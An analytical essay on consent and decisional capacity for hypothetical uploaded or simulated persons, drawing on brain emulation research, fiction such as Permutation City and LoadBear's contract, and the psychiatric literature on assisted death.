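# Consent and self-determination for uploaded or simulated persons

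## What an uploaded person is and what counts as consent

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a human mind from a brain to a computer. The form researchers have studied most is whole brain emulation, in which engineers would scan the structure of a particular brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on a computer. The model should behave much as the original brain did. An upload, or uploaded person, is a person whose mind runs on a computer and derives from such a scan. Uploads belong to the wider class of simulated persons, who exist only as running computations, whether or not anyone copied them from a human.

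No uploaded person exists. If one did, she would be unusually dependent on other people, because the operator (whoever controls the hardware she runs on) could stop, copy, edit or erase her, or return her to an earlier condition. She might ask for some of these things herself. Anyone who writes about the ethics of uploading therefore has to say when her agreement or request is valid, and the nearest existing body of law and evidence concerns living psychiatric patients who ask for assisted death. One reason to start this work early, given by Bradley and Saad (2025) in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, is that useful emulations are not imminent, so nobody yet has an incentive to discount their interests.

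### Scan, model, run

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the source of the field's vocabulary, divides brain emulation into three capabilities: scanning a brain, interpreting the scan as a software model, and simulating the model.

Existing scanning methods destroy the tissue. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe the usual procedure, in which technicians chemically fix the dead brain, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section with an electron microscope. The microscope can resolve single synapses, the junctions between neurons. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, calls this kind of uploading destructive and reports a widespread view that it may be the first kind to become feasible. He foresaw no near-term technology that could record a living brain in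 the same detail without harming it.

Software then aligns the images, traces each neuron through the stack and identifies its type and its synapses. Modellers use the result to estimate the quantities a simulation needs, such as how strongly one cell drives another, and combine them with equations for how each part changes over time. A computer runs the model by repeatedly applying those equations to every part, while a simulated body, and possibly a simulated environment, supplies sensations and receives movements. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, estimates that simulating a human brain would take roughly ten billion billion arithmetic operations a second and one to three petabytes of memory. Because of these requirements, an early upload would be unlikely to own the computer she ran on.

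Engineers could do all this without understanding how the brain as a whole works. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules governing them would be enough, even if no one knew how these produce intelligence or consciousness. An operator might therefore be able to pause, copy and restart a sick upload at will, yet have no more idea than a present-day psychiatrist of how to cure her.

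People often use "emulation" and "simulation" interchangeably, but Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, from a simulation, which matches only the outward results. Zanichelli and colleagues adopt this distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. A simulated person, as defined above, does more than match outward results, and a chatbot trained on a dead person's letters is not an upload.

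By the autumn of 2026 nobody had come close to emulating a human brain. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, measured about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole, and proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of its neurons. Human-scale simulations had run on supercomputers, but they used simplified neurons and were tests of feasibility. No laboratory had simultaneously recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's individual neurons. Work on the fruit fly was much further along. The newest wiring map, of an adult male's central nervous system, covers over 166,000 neurons, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and in September 2026 hobbyists were connecting it to video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined these demonstrations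 in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The map gives the number of connections between neurons but omits their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of the cells, and most of the demonstrations whose source he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls a human simulation "likely a few decades away", while Bradley and Saad allow that it may never be feasible. Both are judgments, and nobody has a trend line from flies to people that would support a date.

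### The assumption of personhood

Everything that follows assumes that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain is a conscious person, though faithfulness alone does not establish this. Sandberg and Bostrom rank the field's possible successes from a list of brain parts up to an emulation of one individual's brain, with that person's memories and skills. Above that they place an emulation that has experiences and one that counts as a continuation of the original person, but they decline to examine either. The assumption covers experience, but not whether the upload is the same person who was alive before the scan, which depends on the theory of identity.

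The main reason to accept the assumption is substrate independence. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) states it as the thesis that conscious experience can accompany the right computational structures on many kinds of physical material, including silicon as well as carbon. Chalmers argues for it with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with devices that respond to every input exactly as the old cells did. Her behaviour never changes, and she still says that she is conscious. If her consciousness vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would have ended all of her experience, which is very hard to believe. If it faded, at some stage she would have lost her experience of colour or sound, say, while believing that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds that implausible too, and concludes that she is most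 likely still conscious after the last neuron is replaced, when she is in effect an upload.

The argument is good, but Chalmers explicitly assumes that a device can duplicate what a neuron does. The fading case also seems absurd mainly to people who expect a person's beliefs about her experience to stay accurate as it changes. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on life will answer that her behaviour stays the same by stipulation, so her reports could not reveal a loss of experience.

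The main reason to doubt that an upload would be conscious is that consciousness may need biology. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) defends a strong version of this view, in which consciousness belongs to living, metabolising things and is not a pattern that can be copied elsewhere. Uploading would then be incoherent, like trying to move a landscape by copying its map. The paper's argument relies on idealism, the doctrine that consciousness is basic to reality and does not arise from matter, so a reader who rejects idealism can reject the argument. Other biological theories don't rely on idealism. Chalmers replies to these theories that nobody knows how neurons produce experience either, and that nobody has identified a difference in principle between cells and circuits that would explain why only cells could produce it. No instrument detects consciousness,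 so the dispute may well continue after the first emulation.

If the biological view is right, erasing an upload destroys a file, and there is no one whose consent could matter. *Replication Ethics* (2017), which adopts the same working assumption, concludes that emulations without consciousness presumably carry no ethical weight. Most of the problem would remain under a weaker premise. Bradley and Saad hold that a system deserves moral consideration once there is a non-negligible probability that it has its own interests. Sandberg, whom BioEdge quotes on emulated animals, recommends treating any emulation as though it could have the mental properties of the original.

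### Operations on a mind

An instance is one running copy of a simulated person. A saved state is a record of her mind at one moment that an operator can use to start an instance. The operations that matter most for consent differ in what they do to instances and saved states and in what the person experiences.

| Operation | Effect on the running instance and the stored data | Effect on the person's experience |
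|---|---|---|
| Pause | The operator stops the instance and keeps its state. | No time passes for her. When she resumes, the world has moved on and she has not. |
| Rollback | The operator replaces the running instance with an earlier saved state. | The person who continues remembers nothing after the date of that state. |
| Deletion | The operator destroys the running instance and its current state. Other saved states may remain. | Her experience stops. No record survives of what she lived through since the last save. |
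| Permanent deletion | The operator destroys every instance and every saved state. | Her experience stops, and nothing remains from which it could resume. |
| Restoration | After she has stopped running or died, someone starts an instance from a saved state or a preserved brain. | The restored person continues from the moment of the record, with a gap she did not experience. |

Rolling back an upload has the same effect on its data as deleting the current instance and starting an older one, unless the operator stores the current state first. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg speaks of "partial deaths" when an emulation is destroyed and restored without the memories since its last backup, and suggests that these do not seem as bad as ordinary death. The difference between deletion and permanent deletion looks much larger than the difference between rollback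 and deletion. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) contrasts erasing the last copy, which it likens to murder, with erasing one copy among several, which seems at worst like damage to property. Yet whether a deletion is permanent may depend on a storage archive that the upload cannot inspect.

A person might be restored from a preserved brain rather than a computer file. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 people who work on preserving humans after legal death in the hope of later revival. Respondents rated emulation as the revival method most likely to arrive first for brains preserved with current techniques, but they disagreed about whether it would really revive anyone.

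Durations also need care, because an upload's subjective time, the time she lives through, depends on how fast the computation runs. Bostrom and Shulman take the two to be proportional. If she ran at a hundred times ordinary speed, a three-day "cooling-off period" ordered by an operator would last about ten months for her.

Clinicians cannot stop a living patient's illness for a year while somebody looks for a better drug, and they cannot bring her back if a decision proves mistaken. An argument about uploads that relies on pausing or restoring a mind therefore does not apply to living people who ask to die.

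### What makes consent valid

Medical ethics and law ordinarily treat consent as valid when a person has adequate information, chooses voluntarily and has decision-making capacity. She has adequate information if she knows in broad terms what others propose to do, what the risks are and what the alternatives are, including doing nothing. Her choice is voluntary if nobody has coerced or manipulated her into it. Capacity is the ability to understand, appreciate, reason about and express a particular choice, so a person can have it for one decision and lack it for another.

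Each condition is harder to satisfy for an upload. To be informed about deletion, she needs to know which saved states exist, who holds them and whether the operator can really destroy them all. Voluntariness is the most difficult condition. Courts and doctors look for outside pressure from a relative or an institution, but an operator might alter an upload's motives directly so that she sincerely agrees. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent does not reliably protect digital minds, even ones as capable as a human adult, particularly where someone has engineered the consent. A model faithful enough to preserve a person's memories and character would presumably also preserve her vulnerability to mental illness, so an upload can lack the capacity to consent.

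Valid consent removes one objection to an act but does not oblige anyone to perform it. A surgeon, for example, may decline an operation that a competent patient wants. Similarly, an upload who asks to be deleted needs someone else to do it, and that person has to decide whether to agree.

### The case of Ines

Ines is an invented example. At 58 she consents to a destructive scan, and an operator starts an instance of her and saves its state every six months. She runs at the speed of a biological brain, so a calendar month is a month for her. Two years after the scan, she becomes severely depressed. Four months into the illness, after one treatment has failed, she asks the operator to delete her permanently.

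Ines's biological brain no longer exists, and her last saved state from before her depression is eight months old. The operator saved it four months before she fell ill and, following a six-monthly schedule, saved the next one two months into the depression. The earlier state lacks the last eight months of her life, including four months when she was well, while the later one already contains the illness.

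It is unclear whether her consent to the scan at 58 covered the saved states, and whether it committed her to running for as long as the operator likes. She is making her present request during an illness that often brings hopelessness. The illness may leave her unable to weigh this decision, or she may be able to weigh it but be in despair. Only one treatment has failed so far. May the operator insist on a second or a fifth, and does it matter that he could pause her while others look for something better?

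The older state gives the operator other options. He could start it and ask an Ines who is not depressed what should happen to the one who is, but it is far from obvious that her answer should count for more. He could roll Ines back to that state and call it treatment, though she did not ask for this and would lose eight months. Or he could delete the running instance, keep the archive and tell himself that he had honoured the request. If he intends to destroy everything, someone has to confirm that he has done it, and perhaps someone other than him should make the decision, since he pays for the hardware and might profit from her copies. It is also unclear whether anyone may start a forgotten saved state that turns up ten years later, healthy and with no memory of having wanted to die.

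## Consent to being scanned, copied and run

Ines consented to a destructive scan, but a scan only produces data. Somebody then has to start an instance from the data, and somebody has to decide how fast she will run, whom she may talk to and who may alter her. She could agree to the scan but refuse to be started, or agree to both but object to the conditions in which she woke. Surgical patients seldom need to consider these questions separately, because waking up is part of the plan and they can leave the hospital afterwards.

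Bradley and Saad imagine a company, OpenMind, that scans the brains of thousands of eager volunteers. It averages the scans into a single emulation, Emma, then tests her, edits her, erases her memories and sells copies of her. The volunteers may have given valid consent to being scanned, but none of them is Emma, and nobody asked her whether she consented to being run, tested, altered or copied.

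### The scan as a medical decision

A scan that destroys the brain of a living person kills her body. Live Science, reporting on Sandberg (2014), *Ethics of brain emulations*, described it as equivalent to assisted suicide with an unknown probability of "success". The comparison fits Ines if she was alive when the procedure began, as the rest of this discussion assumes. A scan that begins after natural death is closer to donating one's body.

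For Ines, success requires that the scan captures enough of her brain, that the resulting model is conscious, and that the conscious person is her. If she gave each condition an even chance, assuming the earlier ones were met, her overall chance would be one in eight. Surgeons learn how well a new heart operation works by counting the survivors. Engineers could also measure the quality of their scans, but an upload with Ines's memories would say she was Ines whether or not that was true, so part of the probability would remain unknown even after a thousand apparently successful scans.

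Minerva and Sandberg (2017), in *Euthanasia and Cryothanasia*, argue that ending a life to preserve the brain through cryonics differs ethically from euthanasia. Cryonics keeps a body or brain at very low temperature in the hope that future medicine can revive the person. Cryonics staff may begin only after legal death, and by then a disease may have ruined the brain. The mathematician Thomas Donaldson, who was found to have a brain tumour in 1988, sued two years later for the right to be preserved before the tumour destroyed his brain, and lost. Buben (2023), in *Dying to Live*, reports that the courts thought such a right would amount to sanctioning assisted suicide, whereas Donaldson saw preservation as "a draconian treatment that was my only chance to stay alive".

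Minerva and Sandberg call what he wanted "cryothanasia". They argue that someone who asks for euthanasia wants her suffering to end and accepts that she will die, whereas someone who asks for cryothanasia wants to live longer and accepts an interruption. The usual objections to euthanasia, such as that doctors must never kill, therefore seem not to apply. Minerva and Sandberg also appeal to the doctrine of double effect, which permits some acts with foreseeable bad consequences if the act itself is not wrong and the good it aims at is large enough. Killing fails the first condition, but temporarily stopping the processes of life might meet it, since surgeons already do this when they cool a patient and halt her circulation during an operation.

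The objection they take most seriously is that cryonics probably won't work, and that a sincere intention to live longer does not turn a fatal act into a pause. They reply that nobody can estimate the probability, so preservation counts as an experimental treatment rather than a futile one, and that many American states let terminal patients try unapproved drugs. But they concede that those drugs have passed a first phase of human testing. Surgeons who halt a patient's circulation also know from earlier patients that they can restart it, while nobody has revived a preserved human. Preservation is a pause only if revival becomes possible. A living patient who underwent it today would be dead by every current legal and clinical test, and her doctor could not rely on the argument to say otherwise.

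Their proposed limit is more useful than their distinction. It counts life in quality-adjusted years, which weight each year by how good it is. Preservation before natural death is rational only if the years a patient gives up are fewer than the years she might gain multiplied by the probability of gaining them. With a 1 per cent chance of ten more good years, she could give up a tenth of a year, or a little over a month. With a 1 per cent chance of 80 more years, she could give up 0.8 of a year. (The manuscript in Oxford's archive puts this second limit at eight years, apparently because of a slipped decimal point.)

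Donaldson's history shows how hard the rule is to apply. His cancer went into remission, and cryonics staff did not preserve him until 2006. If he had won his case in 1990 and acted at once, he would have lost about sixteen years, twenty times what the rule permits at those odds. Buben thinks this good fortune does little to weaken the case for patients in the same position. That is partly fair, but patients have to decide based on a prognosis, which can be wrong, as Donaldson's was.

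A healthy person has much more to lose. If Ines, at 58, had 25 good years ahead of her and expected 80 years as an upload, she would need more than a 31 per cent chance of success. If a salesman promised her a thousand years, 2.5 per cent would be enough. Minerva and Sandberg recognise this danger and answer that a rational optimist should give some weight to the sceptics, and that for most people staying alive is probably the safer way to reach the future. Buben considers a healthy 43-year-old who might do better not to wait, if doctors learn to halt ageing before they learn to reverse it. That reason mostly does not apply to an upload, who needs no young body, although she would keep whatever effects ageing had already had on her brain.

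Cryonics keeps the brain intact so that it might be repaired later, which a destructive scan rules out. A patient who doubts that an upload would be her could consistently accept cryonics and refuse the scan.

In *The Ethics of Exponential Life Extension through Brain Preservation*, Cerullo (2016) defends access to brain preservation on the basis of patient autonomy. Medical ethics already lets patients choose or refuse procedures, within reasonable limits on resources. Cerullo regards preservation followed by emulation as a life-saving procedure, so he thinks only evidence of serious harm to society could justify denying it to someone who wants it, and he finds no such harm. He assumes that clinical trials have shown the method preserves the brain's wiring, that the procedure begins after brain death, and that the patient is convinced she will survive as an emulation.

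He concludes from these assumptions that she "correctly" views the procedure as life-saving, but her believing this does not make it true. Trials could show that her wiring had survived, but this would not show that she would. Cerullo expects most people to be persuaded when the first human emulation reports being the same person, but the emulation would report this just as confidently if it were false.

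The appeal to autonomy is stronger without the claim that the patient is right. People can validly consent to an experiment if they understand that it is one, and someone whose preservation starts after death gives up little except money. Cerullo adds that if nobody ever revives her, she is no worse off than if she had never chosen preservation. But somebody might revive her into a life she would hate. His case is therefore strong for preservation after death and weaker for emulation afterwards. It does not by itself justify scanning a living person who could lose years of life.

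In *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self* (2018), Hayworth wants to develop brain preservation into a procedure that doctors could offer terminal patients. He expects people to ask whether safeguards are even possible when nobody will know for decades or centuries if the procedure worked. Some are possible, since clinicians can check that a patient understands how uncertain the outcome is, has heard about palliative care and about preservation after a natural death, and is not being pressured. Checking for pressure matters more than Minerva and Sandberg allow. They see no exploitation because nobody offers the patient a reward, but Buben points out that early preservation could replace expensive weeks of hospice or intensive care, and that insurers might take an interest. An insurer that saved money this way would have a reason to encourage patients to choose early preservation.

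### Agreeing on behalf of the person who wakes

Even if a person properly consented to the scan, the person who wakes afterwards may object to having been woken. Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) begins with such a case. Paul Durham has already made four software copies of himself, and each chose to end itself almost immediately, according to Fantasy Literature's review. The law in the novel guarantees every Copy this option, but the fifth Copy finds that the flesh-and-blood Durham has disabled it. Durham believed that the first four had lacked resolve, according to SuperSummary's *Permutation City*. The Copy is furious, but he cannot leave, so he demands to be treated as a collaborator, and the original eagerly agrees.

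A faithful copy would remember everything up to the scan, including any decision to go ahead with it, but that decision does not bind the Copy. If he and Durham are two people, Durham had no authority to consent for him, because one competent adult cannot consent for another. If they are one person, the Copy's objection is that person's own, and it is more recent than the decision to be scanned. A patient may withdraw her consent during treatment, and a doctor cannot override her by pointing to the form she signed earlier. An advance directive can sometimes govern the treatment of a patient who is no longer competent. The fifth Copy is angry, but nothing in the opening suggests that he is not competent.

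Durham also had unusually good evidence of what the fifth Copy would want, because four people with the same memories and character had tried this life and left it. He removed the exit anyway, though a short delay before it worked might have been defensible, since he could reasonably have worried that a Copy in its first minutes was too shocked to decide well. The collaboration that follows is poor evidence of consent, because the Copy agreed to it only after losing the alternative.

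The blurb for the novel *Permutation City* on PaperBackSwap describes the exit as "waking up to normal flesh-and-blood life again". That makes sense only if the Copy and Durham are the same person, and even then Durham has been awake the whole time. Ines would have no flesh-and-blood life to wake up to, because her scan destroyed the brain it copied.

The original's consent still matters because it gives an operator the right to start the first instance, which he would otherwise lack, and because it is the best guide to the instance's wishes until she can speak for herself. Ines's signature at 58 plausibly covered the scan and the first start. It covered the saved states only if somebody had told her about them, and it did not commit her to running for as long as the operator liked. She might also have specified how much damage to her mind would be too much. Sandberg told Live Science that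 early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations to whom researchers would owe care. The article left open whether anyone may store such a person while trying to make a better version.

The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt argues in *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that consent could instead come from a review committee. She writes about "mindclones", conscious software that reproduces a particular person from digital records of that person's life. No one can consent to their own creation, she argues, but parents consent to experimental treatment for a newborn, and a committee could do the same for a mindclone as long as it put the mindclone's interests ahead of the experiment.

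She also describes how the committee would proceed. Developers would first build the capacity to reason, then add emotions that nobody would feel yet, then the memories of the person they were copying. They would connect the parts only after that, at first partially and briefly, and the committee would approve a longer trial once the previous one had caused no pain or fear. If instruments showed a serious problem, the developers would put the mindclone to sleep.

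The comparison with a newborn is weak in one respect, because a sick baby already exists and needs treatment, whereas a mind that nobody has started has no need that starting it would meet. Starting an upload in stages would also be hard, because a brain scan yields a whole person at once, and her makers might not understand her brain well enough to run only part of it. A proxy's authority ends when the person can decide for herself. A newborn takes years to reach that point, but an upload of a healthy adult might reach it within an hour, so a committee could at most approve starting her and the conditions she first runs under.

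Rothblatt expects the first mindclones to arise with little or no formal protection, because regulators will not believe that there is anyone to protect. The committee would then be absent from the earliest and most dangerous trials.

Rothblatt's second answer does not require a committee. She argues that a mindclone and its biological original are one person, so the original's request is enough, just as a patient may authorise any number of operations on her own face. On her view, any pain would belong to an existing person who now has two bodies, one of them software. Yet the biological Durham feels none of his Copy's distress. The surgical patient may also refuse her next operation, so on Rothblatt's view of identity an operator would have to respect the mindclone's refusal as that of the same person.

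### The LoadBear contract

If the original's consent runs out soon after the upload wakes, someone has to settle the terms on which the upload continues. *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, a piece of fiction by the pseudonymous DataPacRat (2015), sets out such terms as a user manual from 2040. In the story, LoadBear died in 2028, and a society of enthusiasts had his preserved brain scanned in 2037, as he had wished. His running copies have since agreed to let anyone download his first saved state and start more copies, hoping that wide distribution will make permanent deletion unlikely. In return, anyone who starts a copy must keep to a contract.

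Under the first term, a new copy owes his operator for the computing power he uses. The debt must be reasonable, and the copy must go free if he has no fair chance of paying it off. The operator should at least stop charging interest while the copy is paused. If the operator tries to make other copies pay, LoadBear considers himself free and the operator liable for the debt.

DataPacRat's prices suggest how the debt would put pressure on LoadBear. Renting the hardware costs about $7,000 a year, and an unmodified LoadBear works about 2,184 hours a year, so he must earn roughly $3.20 an hour to break even. Software that shortens his sleep and a few other changes to his mind would let him work more than half the time, lowering his break-even wage to about $1.60. He may refuse the changes, but he has a financial reason to accept them even before anyone asks for his consent.

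The operator must also give LoadBear uncensored contact with at least one outside body, such as the Canadian government or a network of other LoadBears, so that outsiders can confirm the operator is keeping the terms. If the operator cuts him off, LoadBear regards himself as free and will probably try to move to another server. That freedom helps only a copy who can get out. DataPacRat mentions one who lost his connection and worked alone for thirty subjective years. When he finally found a way around the limits on his software, the computer that contained him shut him down. Who would enforce the contract against a determined operator is a separate problem.

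Editing LoadBear requires his permission, or confirmation from a recognised third party that editing him without it is the least bad option. He might accept even an extreme change if asked politely. If the operator simply demands a change, for example that LoadBear love the operator, LoadBear treats the demand as a plan to delete him and run a different program in his place. The editing term is the most sensible one in the contract, because a change of motives should be put to the person who exists before the change.

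Rollback also requires prior consent, because it deletes the active copy. Slowing a copy down does not. The recommended treatment for a LoadBear whom nobody wants any more is to pause him and store his state. An operator could therefore pause a troublesome copy for a century without his consent, but would need it to roll him back by a day. Gizmodo, in an article that quotes Sandberg, asked whether an emulation has a right to live in real time. A copy running at a hundredth of normal speed could hardly hold a conversation with the outsiders he is entitled to contact.

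The last of these terms deals with impairment. An operator may not get LoadBear drunk, obtain his agreement to something and hold him to it once he is sober. Only a competent mind can consent, and nobody can waive any term of the contract on his behalf. Doctors apply much the same rule to a patient's capacity to consent.

Nobody would call LoadBear's acceptance of the contract voluntary if both parties were human. A new copy's memories stop at his death in 2028, years before his other copies wrote the terms. He had asked to be revived, but they decided to let strangers start him for work. A prepared script helps him adjust quickly to being software and to the contract already being in force, so he first hears of the contract while disoriented, from a stranger who can delete him. DataPacRat openly says that LoadBear cooperates partly because keeping the bargain gives the operator a reason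 to leave him running.

LoadBear may agree to deletion if an operator proposes it, but none of the listed terms entitles him to it. DataPacRat gave him an unusually strong wish to survive, so the omission matters little to him. Under the same contract, Ines could refuse a rollback and veto an edit, but she would still have no right to the deletion she was asking for.

### Consent that somebody has arranged

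An operator could keep every term of LoadBear's contract and still exploit him. Bostrom and Shulman hold that nobody should put a digital mind to work without its informed consent if it can give such consent. They think this safeguard is insufficient, partly because consent can be engineered and partly because an unusually compliant individual may copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass if such workers are in demand.

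A company could engineer consent, as OpenMind might by training Emma until she gladly agreed to everything it did to her. Bradley and Saad object that she could not have consented to the training that produced her consent, because the training came first. Her consent would also be uninformed, because OpenMind routinely deceives her to test her. They add that the evidence of consent should be especially strong when a procedure harms someone for other people's benefit, as it should be when someone offers a kidney to a stranger. They also argue that Emma's agreement at one stage does not show that she would still agree after further changes.

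LoadBear's editing term blocks the crudest version of this when operators obey it. In one of DataPacRat's cases, a trafficking ring violates the term by altering copies of him so that they will not report its crimes. Police later recover twenty damaged survivors whom nobody yet knows how to cure.

Selection is harder to block because it requires no editing. Suppose operators offer a harsh contract to 1,000 uploads, 999 refuse, and the operators make 100,000 copies of the one who accepts. About 99 per cent of all the uploads now consent, and each may do so competently, with full information and in keeping with her real character. That percentage reflects only whom the operators copied and is not evidence that the terms are fair, since nearly everyone who was free to refuse them did.

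LoadBear looks like a product of this kind of selection. The manual advertises his taste for solitude as suiting him to jobs so isolated that they would drive more sociable emulations insane. It lists 2,387 running copies. Another 182, about one in fourteen of the total, have stopped reporting, and the other copies presume or know that they have been paused or deleted.

An operator could also obtain consent by starting the same saved state many times, varying what each copy is told, and keeping whichever wording gets agreement. Each copy would be unaware of the earlier attempts that the operator had learned from. Durham used repetition more crudely. After four refusals, he removed the fifth Copy's means of refusing. LoadBear's start-up script comes from other LoadBears, who presumably wish him well, but an operator could refine their own script through repeated trials without altering the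 simulated brain.

Copying willing people may still be acceptable in some cases. Employers already prefer applicants who like the work, and a LoadBear who enjoys thirty quiet years with a library may have a better life than many people who chose their jobs more freely. Bradley and Saad discuss the philosopher Steve Petersen, who defends creating artificial persons who want above all to serve. Bostrom and Shulman also think it is generally acceptable to design a mind with particular motives, but they would avoid creating one that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation. That standard depends on how the person's life goes, and she could agree to a life that goes badly.

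A contract such as LoadBear's would therefore need some protections that no copy could waive. At present a competent copy can waive any of them, including contact with outsiders, and operators would have a strong incentive to make more copies of whichever one waived the most. The drafters could set a minimum standard of welfare and test the proposed terms on people not selected for their willingness to accept them. They could also require operators to renew each copy's consent periodically, with an outsider present.

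Egan's lawmakers guaranteed copies an exit. This protects a copy who uses it, subject to whatever checks on capacity she needs. Repeated departures are also evidence about the life the operator offers. For that evidence to count, the law would also have to prohibit him from repeatedly starting new copies until one stays.

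## Judging whether a person is fit to decide to die

An exit that no operator could disable would protect a copy from someone like Durham. But a copy could also use it while delirious, or when she would have changed her mind by the evening. Somebody therefore has to judge whether the person asking to leave is able to make that decision. The best-known test comes from the psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum, who devised it for living patients consenting to medical treatment.

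*Assessment of decisional capacity* (Kupsch, Gather and colleagues, 2025) summarises the four parts of the test. The patient must understand the information relevant to the decision. She must also appreciate it, which means applying it to herself and acknowledging her illness and the treatments open to her. She must be able to weigh the options and their consequences in a logically consistent way, and to express a choice. For example, a man with a gangrenous foot might be able to explain that untreated gangrene kills, but insist that his own foot is only dirty. He understands the information but does not appreciate it.

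Doctors normally presume that an adult has capacity and test it only when something gives them reason for doubt. When a patient asks to die, the doctor often has to establish capacity first. In the Netherlands, where the law permits euthanasia for psychiatric suffering, committees review every reported case. *The Dutch practice of euthanasia and assisted suicide* (Bosma, Mink and colleagues, 2024) describes the committees' code, under which the physician is expected to rule out that a psychiatric disorder has impaired the patient's competence.

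### How far the standard should rise with the stakes

Many ethicists accept a sliding standard, which becomes stricter as the decision becomes more dangerous, but they disagree about how. In one version, a riskier decision requires more ability, while in the other, the required ability stays the same but the assessor needs better evidence that the patient has it. According to *Assisted death in eating disorders* (Roff and Cook-Cottone, 2024), scholars disagree about the first version, but most accept at least the second. An assessor who is fairly sure that a patient has capacity might let her refuse a sleeping pill but want much more evidence before anyone helped her to die, because nobody could correct a mistake.

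The first version has the awkward implication that a patient could be competent to accept a life-saving operation but not to refuse it, although she needs the same facts for either decision. Agreeing with the doctor would then take less ability than disagreeing with him. Refusal is more dangerous, as defenders can reply, but that is a reason to check her abilities more carefully, which the second version already requires.

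The second version can also go wrong if an assessor demands more evidence than anyone could supply. One of the 38 articles reviewed in *Forensic-psychiatric and medico-legal challenges in euthanasia and assisted suicide* (Tripi, Giantesani and colleagues, 2026) describes competence for assisted death as impossible to assess. Anyone who believes that should argue openly for a ban, because a test that nobody can pass has the same effect while leading patients to think their requests were fairly considered.

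*Improving control over euthanasia of persons with psychiatric illness*, a commentary on Belgium's first criminal trial over euthanasia, takes a more workable position. It rejects any presumption that psychiatric patients lack capacity and recommends case-by-case assessment, with a high standard where life is at stake. The trial also showed that a high standard achieves little without records. The attending physician had seen the patient three times and spoken to her by telephone, but his file on her request contained only three short entries.

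### Depression and the future

Depression is the hard case for the four-part test. Psychiatrists long regarded it as a disorder of mood that leaves the intellect mostly intact, a view that *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* traces to the early nineteenth century. On that view, a depressed patient lacks capacity only if she is also psychotic. A 2013 review by Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen, *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, found 17 relevant publications and continuing uncertainty about how far depression affects capacity.

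*The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III* (Grisso and Appelbaum, 1995) provides the most informative measurements. Researchers in three American cities tested 75 people in hospital with schizophrenia, 92 with major depression and 82 with heart disease. They matched each patient with a healthy volunteer of the same sex and race and similar age, education and occupation. To measure understanding, they described an illness and its treatments and asked participants to explain them back. To measure reasoning, they asked which treatment an imaginary patient should choose and why, and set some problems in logic and probability. To measure appreciation, which they could test only in the patients, they asked how far each patient agreed with statements about their own disorder and the possible benefit of treatment.

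| Group | Impaired understanding | Impaired reasoning | Impaired appreciation | Adequate on every measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 28.0% | 24.0% | 22.6% | 48.1% |
| Depression | 5.4% | 7.6% | 11.9% | 76.1% |
| Heart disease | 7.3% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 87.8% |
| Healthy volunteers | 2.4% | 2.0% | not tested | 96.0% |

About three-quarters of the depressed patients did adequately on everything, so being in hospital with depression does not by itself make someone unable to make medical decisions. The patients most often had difficulty with appreciation. About 14 per cent tended not to acknowledge that treatment could help them, compared with none of the heart patients, most often because they said they were "too sick" for anything to work. To exclude ordinary pessimism, the researchers gave a patient a low score only if she kept her belief after the interviewer asked hypothetical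 questions designed to remove the grounds for it.

The severity of the depression did not significantly predict any of these scores, so an assessor cannot infer capacity or incapacity from a score on a depression questionnaire. The study probably understates the problem, because some doctors asked the researchers not to approach their most disturbed patients. Its participants were also making decisions about treatment, not asking to die, and a person who can choose sensibly between two drugs may not be able to decide sensibly whether to go on living.

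Hopelessness could interfere with a person's ability to apply what she knows to herself, and questions about facts would miss this. In the interviews analysed in *Disturbed Experience of Time in Depression*, depressed people still experienced time as running from past to future, but they felt less able to influence what came next, and the present seemed a meaningless daily repetition. Someone in this condition might correctly report that most patients recover and still be unable to see recovery as possible for her. She would pass a test of understanding, and probably one of reasoning too, since her conclusion follows from what she believes about her future.

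But a hopeless belief may also be true. A patient whose illness has outlasted many treatments has evidence for her pessimism, and an assessor who treats all pessimism as a symptom will never find her competent. A better test, which the MacArthur interviewers used, is whether the belief responds to evidence. The wish to die is also a recognised symptom of depression, so it gives an assessor a reason to look closely. But if the wish alone proved incapacity, no one who asked to die could have capacity. *Assessment of decision-making capacity in patients requesting assisted suicide* (Shaw, Trachsel and Elger, 2018) argues that it is wrong to assume that depressed patients cannot consent. Tripi and colleagues recommend following the request over time, since a wish that comes and goes with the other symptoms is more likely to be a symptom itself.

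### Illness that changes what a person values

Some critics think the four-part test leaves out what matters most. Psychiatric News' *Measuring Capacity in Cases of Physician-Assisted Dying* quotes the psychiatrist John Peteet, who holds that full capacity for this decision has emotional as well as cognitive elements. Anorexia nervosa is the usual example. A patient may know that she is starving, accept that she could die of it, reason correctly about the consequences of refusing food, and still refuse because being thin matters more to her than staying alive. She passes all four parts of the test, but if the illness gave her that priority, her choice may come more from the anorexia than from her.

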